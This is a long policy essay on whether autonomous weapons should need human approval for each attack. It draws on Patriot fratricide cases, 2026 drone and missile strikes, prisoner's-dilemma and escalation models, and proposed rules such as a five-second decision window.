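On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system identified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. In Hawley's account, the missile turned on its own seeker, searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot died. Scharre treats this explanation as possible but says Army investigators never established why the missile hit that aircraft.

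The standby procedure had therefore added a human action but no human decision about the target. Semi-automatic mode would have prevented that accident, because readying a launcher would not have fired it. But an operator with the same training who saw the same false track might well have authorised the shot.

It would also have weakened the defence against real ballistic missiles, which Hawley says requires more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. By Hawley's account, this "took Patriot out of the fight", and it did no harm only because, by luck, no more ballistic missiles came.

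The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. Scharre argues that there could have been many more if people had been unable to halt the system. This is plausible because the misidentification that killed the Tornado's crew could have recurred. Within days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar. But Hawley doubts that the crew who fired the second missile knew they had hit an F/A-18. Commanders halted the system because they learned of the loss, not because an operator noticed a mistake on the screen.

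### How approval becomes empty

The software's classification, the electronic identification signal and the crew's judgement could each have saved the Tornado. Suppose each check fails once in 100 encounters with friendly aircraft. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million encounters. If the crew always accepts the software's classification, only two independent checks remain, and they fail together once in 10,000. Over two million encounters, the expected number of accidents rises from 2 to 200.

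Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. ARI cites earlier research to argue that it gets worse as the time for a decision shrinks. If so, the bias is strongest in fast engagements, where operators already have the least time to check. Air-defence accidents are consistent with this but cannot prove it, because nobody compared the same crews with more and less time.

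Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied accidents involving four of them. They found that operators often did not know how the software classified targets or where it was weak, and had too little information from other sources to question it. The Patriot's trouble recognising friendly aircraft, for example, had already shown up in training. Automation had also left operators with little to do most of the time and a very hard job when something went wrong, which an American general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

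Boredom is a particular problem for a human on the loop, who may watch for hours without having to act. Hawley considers people very poor at this kind of monitoring and writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. This weakens the opposing argument that supervision can replace approval when time is short.

People can also distrust a machine that is right. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from their instruments. In January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 system shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. An Iranian commander said that headquarters had warned of incoming cruise missiles and that the operator could not get through to ask for permission. The operator had about 10 seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in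 manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, the operator mistook the airliner for a missile.

A fair accounting therefore has to include errors that people introduce as well as those they catch. In the worked example, an operator who wrongly rejected 5 real targets would raise the losses from 10 to 15 and the break-even cost from 3.3 to 5. The catch rate matters even more:

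| Share of errors the person catches | Errors caught, out of 5 | Cost of an error at which approval breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 3.3 real targets |
| 20% | 1 | 10 real targets |
| 5% | 0.25 | 40 real targets |
| 0% | 0 | Never |

Accident studies cannot show how often operators catch bad targets. Bode and Watts chose cases in which control had failed, and rejecting a bad target seldom leads to an inquiry. The examples of Petrov and the F-15E crew are biased the other way, because people remember Petrov and the crew for having been right.

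Bode and Watts argue that human control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation around them and can question the system's recommendations. They want international law to require these conditions. In their view, the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado lacked the information, understanding and expertise to overrule the system. The British inquiry also listed causes outside the crew's control, such as the Tornado's faulty transponder and the software's broad criteria for identifying enemy missiles. Bode and Watts also believe that decades of air defence have led armed forces to accept a minimal human role as normal. This is harder to establish, because air defence allows unusually little time for decisions and may not set the pattern for slower attacks.

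### Outside the training data

A catch rate matters most when the software makes many mistakes, which is likely in conditions its designers did not prepare it for. ARI gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Its early training data came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans tried to use Maven to monitor refugee movements there and found that it did not work well until they added satellite images of Ukraine.

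Software may give no warning when it cannot interpret an input reliably. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition systems were shown patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The systems identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A rule that lets a weapon attack only when its software reports very high confidence would not have caught those errors.

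If the error rate in the worked example rises from 5 to 20 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and the operator still catches 60 per cent of the errors, the operator prevents 12 wrong attacks instead of 3. If the delay still loses 10 real targets, the break-even point falls to 0.8, and approval is worth having even if an error does no more harm than wasting a drone. The benefit is smaller if the terrain confuses the operator as well. But an operator who sees the first few mistakes can also call off the remaining attacks, which the calculation leaves out.

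More realistic training can reduce these failures. It cannot cover everything, especially when an enemy is looking for what it left out.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian investigators believed no human pilot had guided the drone, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) in The New York Times. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians.

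The drone was a Molniya, a small aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, it flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The computer's data was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they found stored images of the terrain for navigation and code listing the types of object the drone was trained to attack, such as propane tanks.

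This is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but weaker evidence that it chose its own target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The evidence for target selection is the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

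If the investigators are right, people still made part of the decision. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and pick out a tank there by itself, and nobody could call it back. If the station was the target, the drone only chose where to hit it, which would make this close to terminal guidance. But if the target was whichever propane tank the drone recognised, people had approved a type of object in a small area, and the drone made the engagement decision.

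The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded short of its target. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore not a recognition error, and requiring a person to choose the exact tank beforehand would not have prevented the early explosion. A pilot with live video might have steered clear of the building or noticed the people, as the F-15E crew noticed the church, though pilots hit buildings too. People made the decision to send a bomb to a gas station in a city, and better software would not have corrected it.

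A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the drone's developers had trained it in virtual reality. The investigators have not established whether the drone failed because the real city differed from the simulated one.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a human who approved the attack could also have answered for it. The operators, he writes, "selected a target category, not a victim", and international criminal law generally requires intent. Ramos, by contrast, told his commander at once that the decision to fire had been his. But the people who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia also made a decision, and a court could examine whether it was lawful to aim at the gas station.

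### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and excessive reliance on AI.

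According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

If he is right, a human in the loop approved the attack and did not catch the error. Unlike the Patriot operators, whoever approved it was not facing a missile. A school does not move, so the planners could have taken another hour to look for a newer picture. ARI says automated targeting let American forces attack more targets in Iran than people alone could have processed, and it is unclear whether analysts could examine the recommendations properly. The time pressure came largely from the pace the attackers set themselves.

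### Drop the approval or repair it?

Advocates of full autonomy can cite these failures in their favor. If operators accept nearly everything the machine recommends, requiring approval lets targets escape and protects hardly anyone. It may even do harm, because a commander who believes that someone is checking may use a weapon in places that would otherwise seem too risky. It also provides someone to blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the second Patriot shootdown, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. On this view, dropping the approval and spending the money on better software would be more honest.

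AI can also be compared with fallible people and cruder weapons. Kramer reports an argument that weapons with AI could be safer than unguided bombs and shells, which cannot detect what they will hit. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that US Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after Minab. A machine that compares a target list with recent images might catch errors that tired analysts miss, but it can still leave the decision to a person.

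Defenders of approval can reply that the people in these cases lacked what they needed to judge well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed a set of codes, a working link to headquarters and training that encouraged them to doubt the screen. Whoever approved the Minab strike needed up-to-date intelligence on the building. Removing these people would not have fixed any of the original errors, because the Patriot's software would still have classified the Tornado as a missile and the old intelligence would still have listed the school as a target.

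This reply is convincing where an army can provide the time and information. It is much less convincing against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, where Hawley himself thinks people who control the system too closely could be overwhelmed. Better training may also achieve less than its supporters hope. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests whenever events did not follow the test plan.

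Armies could settle part of this dispute by experiment. They could put false targets into exercises without warning, vary the time and information that operators have, and count how many false targets they reject. If crews with a full minute and good information still approved nearly all of them, there would be little reason to make a weapon wait for their approval. If crews rejected most of them, the delay would be preventing errors, and commanders could compare the harm from those errors with the harm from waiting.

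## What happens when both sides remove the human

An army that stops requiring human approval for attacks may gain an advantage over an opponent that still requires it. If the opponent drops the requirement too, some of that advantage disappears, and both armies have weapons that attack without a person checking for mistakes. The case for removing human approval therefore depends partly on which gains would remain after both sides had removed it.

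### Gains that survive imitation

A Phalanx gun is still useful after every navy has bought one, because it is used to stop missiles and an enemy's Phalanx doesn't make that harder. Savings in staff also last, because if two armies each need fewer drone operators, both have more people for other work.

A head start over another machine lasts only until the other side also stops waiting for approval. In the earlier model of two identical machines that take 5 seconds on average to get a shot, a machine that fires without approval wins 82 per cent of fights against one that waits 5 seconds for it. If neither waits, each wins half, the same as when both wait. The result is mixed for drones that hunt trucks beyond the reach of any communications link, because each army would destroy more of the other's trucks but also lose more of its own.

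In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, expected any lead in the technology to be short. They argued that nuclear weapons require ores and centrifuges, while autonomy is mostly software, which a rival can copy or steal, and the sensors are cheap civilian products. They thought any country already developing armed drones could build a basic autonomous weapon, and the number of such countries had risen from two to ten between 2001 and 2016.

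However, copying a weapon may be easier than learning to use it. Scharre told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "figuring out the best ways of using" a technology matters more in military revolutions than getting it first. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him, Scharre sees the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, with AI taking up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. If he is right, a lead could last as long as the other side takes to retrain its forces.

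### A game that both sides lose

Suppose that two rival armies each choose whether to keep human approval. If only one removes the human, it gains a tactical advantage and its rival loses the same amount. Assume also that an army that removes the human suffers harm from its own wrong attacks, whatever its rival does. If both remove the human, their tactical advantages cancel out, but each still suffers the harm from its errors.

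With a tactical advantage of 5 and a cost of errors of 2, the results are as follows, with A's result first in each cell:

| | B keeps the human | B removes the human |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the human | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| A removes the human | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

A does better by removing the human whether B keeps its own (3 instead of 0) or not (−2 instead of −5). B faces the same choice, so both remove the human and end up with −2 each, although each would have had 0 if both had kept the human. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

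Going first could still be an advantage in a short war. If these figures apply to each year and B takes a year to catch up, A gains 3 in the first year and loses 2 in each later year, which cancels its gain by the middle of the third year. An army that expects to win or lose within months has little reason to consider those later losses.

### The same game with the counter-view's numbers

The counter-view holds that full autonomy adds little to a good semi-autonomous weapon and that its errors are expensive. With a tactical advantage of 1 and a cost of errors of 4, the table becomes:

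| | B keeps the human | B removes the human |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the human | 0, 0 | −1, −3 |
| A removes the human | −3, −1 | −4, −4 |

Now A does better by keeping the human whatever B does. If B keeps the human, A gets 0 instead of −3, and if B removes the human, A gets −1 instead of −4. B lowers A's payoff by 1 when it removes its human, but A would lower its own payoff by another 3 if it did the same.

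In this simple model, an army should remove the human only if:

tactical advantage > cost of errors

The opponent's choice to remove the human does not affect the answer, so "they are doing it" is a poor argument on its own, because it leaves out how much the opponent gains.

The same two armies could be playing both games at once. Close-range fights between machines are closer to the first game, because a few seconds can decide who wins and a mistake may destroy only another machine. Attacks on vehicles in a town are closer to the second, because terminal guidance already produces most of the hits there and a mistake may kill civilians.

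An army may also leave some of the harm out of its calculation. Suppose that errors cause 6 units of harm, but 4 of those fall on civilians in another country whom the army's leaders ignore. The leaders then count only 2 and act as if they were in the first game, even though the second describes the full consequences better.

### The flash crash

In both games, errors do the same harm whether or not the opponent has also removed the human. Critics of full autonomy think this is too optimistic, because two automated forces might provoke each other into actions that neither would take alone. They usually compare this to the stock market.

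Scharre describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 in his book *Army of None* (2018). At 2:32 pm, an American investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. Its program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster.

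The price fell 3 per cent in four minutes and pulled other markets down. At 2:45:28, an automatic safety mechanism stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter new orders. Prices recovered, but more than 20,000 trades had already gone through at absurd prices, some as low as a penny and others as high as $100,000.

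It is less clear that fast machines were to blame. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three previous days. This makes the comparison with war more worrying in one respect, because programs that had behaved normally could still take part in a collapse when conditions changed.

Scharre's other example is simpler. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology textbook. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and a few hours later the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. The daily growth was:

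0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27

A $135 book whose price rises 27 per cent a day reaches $23.7 million in about 51 days, and the price peaked at roughly that level before somebody noticed. Neither program would have kept raising its price against a seller with a fixed price.

Autonomous weapons on both sides could escalate a conflict within seconds. If each side's software answers an attack with 10 per cent more force than it received, the force grows by 21 per cent in each round of two responses and is nearly seven times as large after ten rounds. At 2 seconds per response, the ten rounds take 40 seconds. Two commanders who each took ten minutes to respond would need more than three hours, which would give someone time to telephone the other side.

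One army could prevent this by programming its weapons to respond with less force than they received, as long as the other side's response was not too strong. But it would not know how the other side had programmed its weapons. Altmann and Sauer point out that rivals cannot test their swarms against each other before a crisis. They imagine two swarms close together, each programmed to react to signs of attack within a split second. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a simple fault could start the shooting, and political leaders would learn of it afterwards.

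Scharre argues that people handle such situations better because they can follow vague orders. A soldier can understand an order to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. Scharre doubts that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way, but allows that it might.

### Where the comparison fails

Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office that developed many of its weapons and vehicles, told Scharre that the stock market was a "great analogy" for the unexpected effects of automation. But he was not worried about a flash war, because physical weapons take time to travel. Even a hypersonic weapon might need 20 minutes to fly 700 miles. He made an exception for electronic and cyber warfare, where a disaster could happen in milliseconds.

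This is a good answer to the fear that a whole war could begin and end before anyone noticed, but a weaker one when the weapons are already close together. Two groups of drones 500 metres apart, approaching at a combined 200 km/h, meet in 9 seconds. Leaders might have no say in that clash but still have hours to decide whether to send ships or launch missiles in response.

They would have less time if the drones could call in other weapons. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of new technology, told Scharre that she worried less about any single machine than about networks of them. She gave the example of patrols on the India-Pakistan border, with each side's machines linked to other systems and allowed to escalate in self-defence.

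War is more dangerous than trading in two other respects. First, no authority can make two armies pause, as Altmann and Sauer stress, whereas a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. Under current American rules, described in the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a share stops trading for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds. Second, nobody can undo the sinking of a ship, whereas the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the flash crash.

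There is no military record comparable to the financial one. Stock exchanges trip a handful of circuit breakers on an average day and tripped more than 1,200 on one day in August 2015, but there has been no known flash war. Countries have shot down one another's drones many times without starting a larger conflict, as Syria did with an American one in 2015. Scharre thinks one reason is that the drones had clearly entered someone else's airspace. But China and Japan both claim the Senkaku Islands, and Japan has said it would shoot down Chinese drones there, which China has said it would treat as an act of war. The incidents so far are reassuring about drones but not about automatic retaliation, because people chose how to respond.

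### Speed and nuclear weapons

Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) examines how autonomous weapons might affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which introduces his talk of the same title, he concentrated on the weapons' faster operation and the reduced human control over battlefield choices. He warned that fighting at machine speed may bring quicker defeat as well as quicker victory, NTI's *Risky Business* reports.

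Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains why a quick defeat is dangerous between nuclear powers. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may doubt that it will have time to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch them on the first warning of an attack, or authorize local commanders to launch them. Autonomous weapons could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if none of them carries a nuclear warhead.

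He gives the opposing case at similar length. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Nuclear war plans already allow for a sudden conventional defeat. Software that detected a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. He concludes that governments will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, but he acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

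If escalation is a serious risk, the payoffs in the first game change. Suppose each side loses another 4 when both remove the human, because their machines may start a fight that nobody wanted. Both then get −6 instead of −2. A side that keeps the human when its rival doesn't still gets −5, which is now slightly better than removing the human too.

Each side still gains 3 by being the only one to remove the human, so both have a reason to move first and hope that the other is frightened into restraint. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both get the worst result.

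### Deterrence and cheating

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that restraint is safe only if the other side shares it. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines lethal authority except in areas that move faster than humans can react, such as cyber warfare. But Altmann and Sauer report that he conceded a rival might be more willing to leave such decisions to machines, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. In the first game, an army that keeps the human while its rival cheats gets −5, whereas it would get −2 if it cheated too.

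According to the deterrence argument, a rival will not remove the human if it expects an immediate response in kind, because it would lose its lead before it could use it. This supports only having the ability to remove the human. An army could build weapons with both modes, require human approval by default, and switch to autonomous mode if attacked. But it would have to test the autonomous mode thoroughly beforehand, and the rival would have to trust that the mode was off in the meantime.

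That trust would be hard to establish. Inspectors can count missiles and measure aircraft, but Altmann and Sauer note that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a checkbox on a screen. No state would let foreigners inspect its weapons' software, and even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes. Horowitz also said that limits on autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques", according to Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*.

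Altmann and Sauer propose checking afterwards instead. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that securely recorded its sensor data and every exchange with its operators. A state that suspected another of an illegal attack could demand the encrypted records through an international body. This might work for a disputed strike in peacetime or a limited war, but it would do little against a government that could forge the records, or one that expected to win a major war and ignore the demand.

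How good the checks must be depends on how much a cheat would gain. A treaty discourages cheating if:

chance of detection × penalty > tactical advantage − cost of errors

With the first game's numbers, the right-hand side is 3. If investigators would catch one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed 30, six times the tactical advantage. With the counter-view's numbers, the right-hand side is −3, and neither side would want to cheat even if detection were impossible. Verification is therefore a serious obstacle only for weapons whose tactical advantage exceeds the losses their errors cause, which are unfortunately also the weapons that armies would most want to keep.

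Altmann and Sauer still prefer a binding ban, which 19 governments had called for at the United Nations talks by 2017. Rodriguez reports that Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic. Horowitz suggests a more modest Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give governments a forum to share information about their deployments, making them less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. It would need much less verification than a ban, but it would not stop anyone from removing the human.

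### Stated aims and fielded weapons

Governments respond to what their rivals announce as well as what they build, so an army might remove human approval to match a rival's weapon that does not exist. Past forecasts are a reason for caution. In *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson recalls a British intelligence analyst's 2017 prediction that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed for tens of thousands of drones, while the American armed forces had about 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024.

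The most prominent American plan is a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (quoted in Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, on the anti-war site Antiwar.com).

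*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. A new combatant command requires legislation, but the memo notes that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. It describes the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. Neither goal requires a weapon to choose its own targets, so the command could spend its whole budget on semi-autonomous drones despite its name.

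Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop, but that battlefield results would decide the matter.

Some Chinese scholars have written about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human control. Scharre explains that machines would then make the decisions in large-scale war, and people might at most change the machines' general instructions, like a coach on the sidelines. He thinks this could take several decades. The forecast is not evidence that China's armed forces have adopted this way of fighting as a plan or built weapons for it.

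*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reported that China and Russia both aimed to begin major automation of their forces between 2028 and 2030. China also wanted its Wing Loong drones to depend less on remote operators. But "automation" could mean automating navigation, supply or the choice of targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complained that governments and manufacturers are often vague about which of these tasks their weapons can do.

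China has been more specific about nuclear weapons, agreeing with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control their use. Horowitz lists France and Britain, but not Russia, as having made similar commitments. In 2018, President Putin spoke of a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, though Horowitz notes that its existence is disputed.

General Valery Gerasimov, Russia's most senior officer, wrote about a decade ago that Russia might soon field a "fully robotized unit" for conventional war. Ferguson thinks this looks much less feasible after the army's performance in Ukraine. The best evidence of a Russian weapon choosing its own target comes from the Molniya drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia.

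| | Stated aim or forecast | What public evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 | Supervised ship and base defences in service, and uncrewed fighters on order that officials say will not release weapons without a human decision |
| China | Major automation to begin between 2028 and 2030, and scholars' forecasts of combat too fast for people | Armed drones in service, with little information about who or what chooses their targets |
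| Russia | Major automation to begin between 2028 and 2030, and a "fully robotized unit" | Many semi-autonomous attack drones, and a few that Ukrainian officials say choose their own targets |

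## Arrangements between approving every shot and approving none

In the two games above, each army could only keep human approval or drop it. Real armies have more options. A person can approve several targets at once, set limits before a fight starts, or watch and object. These options differ in when the person decides and in what the weapon does if the person stays silent.

### Five designs

Large swarms may require group approval, in which a person still judges real objects on a screen during the fight, but nobody examines each one.

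A commander can approve a type of target within a set area and period, so the weapon never has to wait for approval of each shot. But the commander decides before knowing what will turn up, and that decision gets less reliable the longer it stands.

With a veto window, the weapon displays its chosen target, counts down and attacks unless someone objects. A five-second veto window takes as long as a five-second approval, but if the operator is overwhelmed or loses the link, the weapon still attacks, whereas one that needs approval does not.

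An automatic defensive mode, like that of Phalanx, also fires without waiting for human approval, but only at objects that threaten the ship or base it protects.

Officers can also limit the types of target allowed under any of these arrangements. They might allow attacks only on radars, only on uncrewed aircraft, or only on objects above a certain speed. Such limits add no delay during the fight, but they depend on how well the sensors can distinguish one type from another.

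### A ship and 30 drones

Suppose a warship detects 30 attack drones approaching from 15 km away. The ship needs 10 seconds to track them and must fire its last shot 20 seconds before they arrive. It can fire one shot every 2 seconds, and each shot destroys a different drone. (Real shots sometimes miss, which would hurt the slower arrangements most because they leave less time to fire again.) An operator needs 5 seconds to check one drone, or 20 seconds to study the whole formation.

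Drones that fly at 200 km/h, about the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed, take 270 seconds to arrive, which leaves 240 seconds for shooting. One operator can approve all 30 shots in 150 seconds. Every arrangement stops the whole raid, and removing the human would only add some time for repeat shots.

If the drones fly at 600 km/h, the speed of Russia's newest jet-powered models, they arrive in 90 seconds, which leaves 60 seconds for shooting. Suppose also that the ship's software has mistaken a helicopter flying towards the ship at 250 km/h for another drone. The table does not count the helicopter.

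| Arrangement | Drones shot down, out of 30 | What happens to the helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| One person approves each shot | 11 | Spared if the operator notices the mistake in 5 seconds |
| Three people share the approvals | 27 | The same |
| One person approves the formation | 20 | Probably spared if it flies apart from the drones |
| Five-second veto on each shot, one operator | 27 | Shot down unless the operator looks at it in time and objects |
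| Area and period approved beforehand | 30 | Shot down if it is inside the area |
| Automatic mode for defence | 30 | Shot down unless the crew switches the mode off first |
| Automatic mode, only for objects faster than 400 km/h | 30 | Spared, because it is too slow |

A single operator fires only 11 shots because the twelfth approval comes just as time runs out. Group approval does better if the operator splits the formation into three batches of ten. The operator still spends 20 seconds looking, but the ship can start firing after 7 seconds and shoots down 26 drones.

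The veto also does well, but only because the ship would fire at about 15 targets that nobody had looked at. The countdowns can overlap, but the operator can still check only about 12 targets in the minute.

The speed limit in the bottom row works best here. The defence loses no shots, and the operator has the whole minute to look at anything the limit excludes. The Johns Hopkins engineers designed similar rules for ship defence, although their example threshold of 500 knots (926 km/h) would be too high for these drones. If the drones were slow, a speed limit would not protect a helicopter, but the crew would have time to approve every shot. The limit would be dangerous near an air route, because it would not exclude airliners.

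A fully autonomous system would also shoot down 30, so on these assumptions it has no advantage over an automatic mode that the crew can switch off.

### Five seconds by law

ARI's proposal would write a minimum decision time into American law. ARI reasons that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time keeps helping noticeably until about 7 seconds. It describes 5 seconds as the low end of the range in which human judgment is possible.

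The research supports this only loosely. In the driving experiment by Lu and colleagues that ARI cites, people kept getting better at judging speed long after 7 seconds. Five seconds might be enough to see how many objects are approaching but not what each one is doing, though an operator already watching the screen may need less time.

ARI also weakens the case for its own number by arguing that in engagements of 10 seconds or less, there is no meaningful difference between manual and automatic mode, because the operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it. If so, many approvals given in 5 seconds would involve as little judgment as those in the Patriot cases. ARI responds that time is necessary for judgment but not sufficient, and that operators also need training, displays that show the reasons for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

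It is also unclear whether the weapon would need the operator's approval to fire or could fire unless the operator vetoed it. ARI says the rule would confine weapons to semi-autonomous operation, which implies approval, but it also says the 5 seconds preserve "some possibility of intervention", which a veto would provide. The proposal doesn't specify how the window would apply to several targets. A single window for all 30 drones would give the operator a sixth of a second for each, while separate windows run one after another would take 150 seconds.

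Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided that Congress was notified, as it is for some cyber and covert operations. The rule would not apply to "time-critical defensive systems" that cannot tolerate any delay.

Allowing the exemption means accepting that some engagements leave less time than a person needs, which few people dispute for a gun firing at a missile 5 seconds away. Outside the exemption, anyone who wanted to skip the human check would have to justify it, and in most attacks the check would have little downside. The exemption therefore mostly limits the speed argument to cases where a person would be too slow.

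It does so imperfectly, because it depends on whether a weapon is defensive as well as on how much time there is. Two ground robots that meet in a street may have only seconds to fire, but the attacking one would need a waiver. A broad definition of "defensive" could cover long-range missiles whose crews have plenty of time.

Jamming is a bigger problem for the proposal. The exemption does not mention lost communications, which is ARI's own strongest case for autonomy. Nobody can use a 5-second window over a broken link, so a commander who wanted a drone to choose its own target would have to waive the rule before launch. On a front where jamming threatens nearly every sortie, the commander could justify a waiver for almost all of them. Congress would be notified of the waivers, but notification alone would not let it refuse them.

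ARI pairs the time limit with a certification requirement, which may help more than the time limit when commanders set limits in advance. Before winning a contract, a manufacturer would have to document the system's training data, its test conditions, the known ways it fails and the missions it is unsuitable for. A commander who approves an area for an hour needs this information because no one will check the individual targets later.

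### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's 2023 directive sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for that judgment. Because the phrase refers to the use of force and not to each target, an officer can exercise the judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time.

The directive still requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that they can understand, because nobody can judge whether to use a weapon without a fair idea of what it will do. The people who authorise an attack must also follow the laws of war. A commander who sent an untested target-hunting drone over a crowded town would have trouble arguing that anyone had exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

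But the standard permits every arrangement in the table above, and even a weapon with the human out of the loop if senior officials approve. This flexibility makes sense, because a ship under missile attack and a drone over a parked truck need different rules. The drawback is that the Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate. Unlike ARI's rule, the standard gives an operator who feels rushed no set number of seconds to cite.

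The United States has taken a similar position in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In a session transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's delegate describes an American proposal that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed the idea but thought it incomplete, because if acting with care were enough, a diligent commander would meet the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". Pakistan wanted people to actually be able to constrain the weapon.

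### What the Red Cross would prohibit and restrict

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. It would restrict all others by type of target, duration, area and scale. It would also keep them away from civilians and require a human supervisor who can switch them off.

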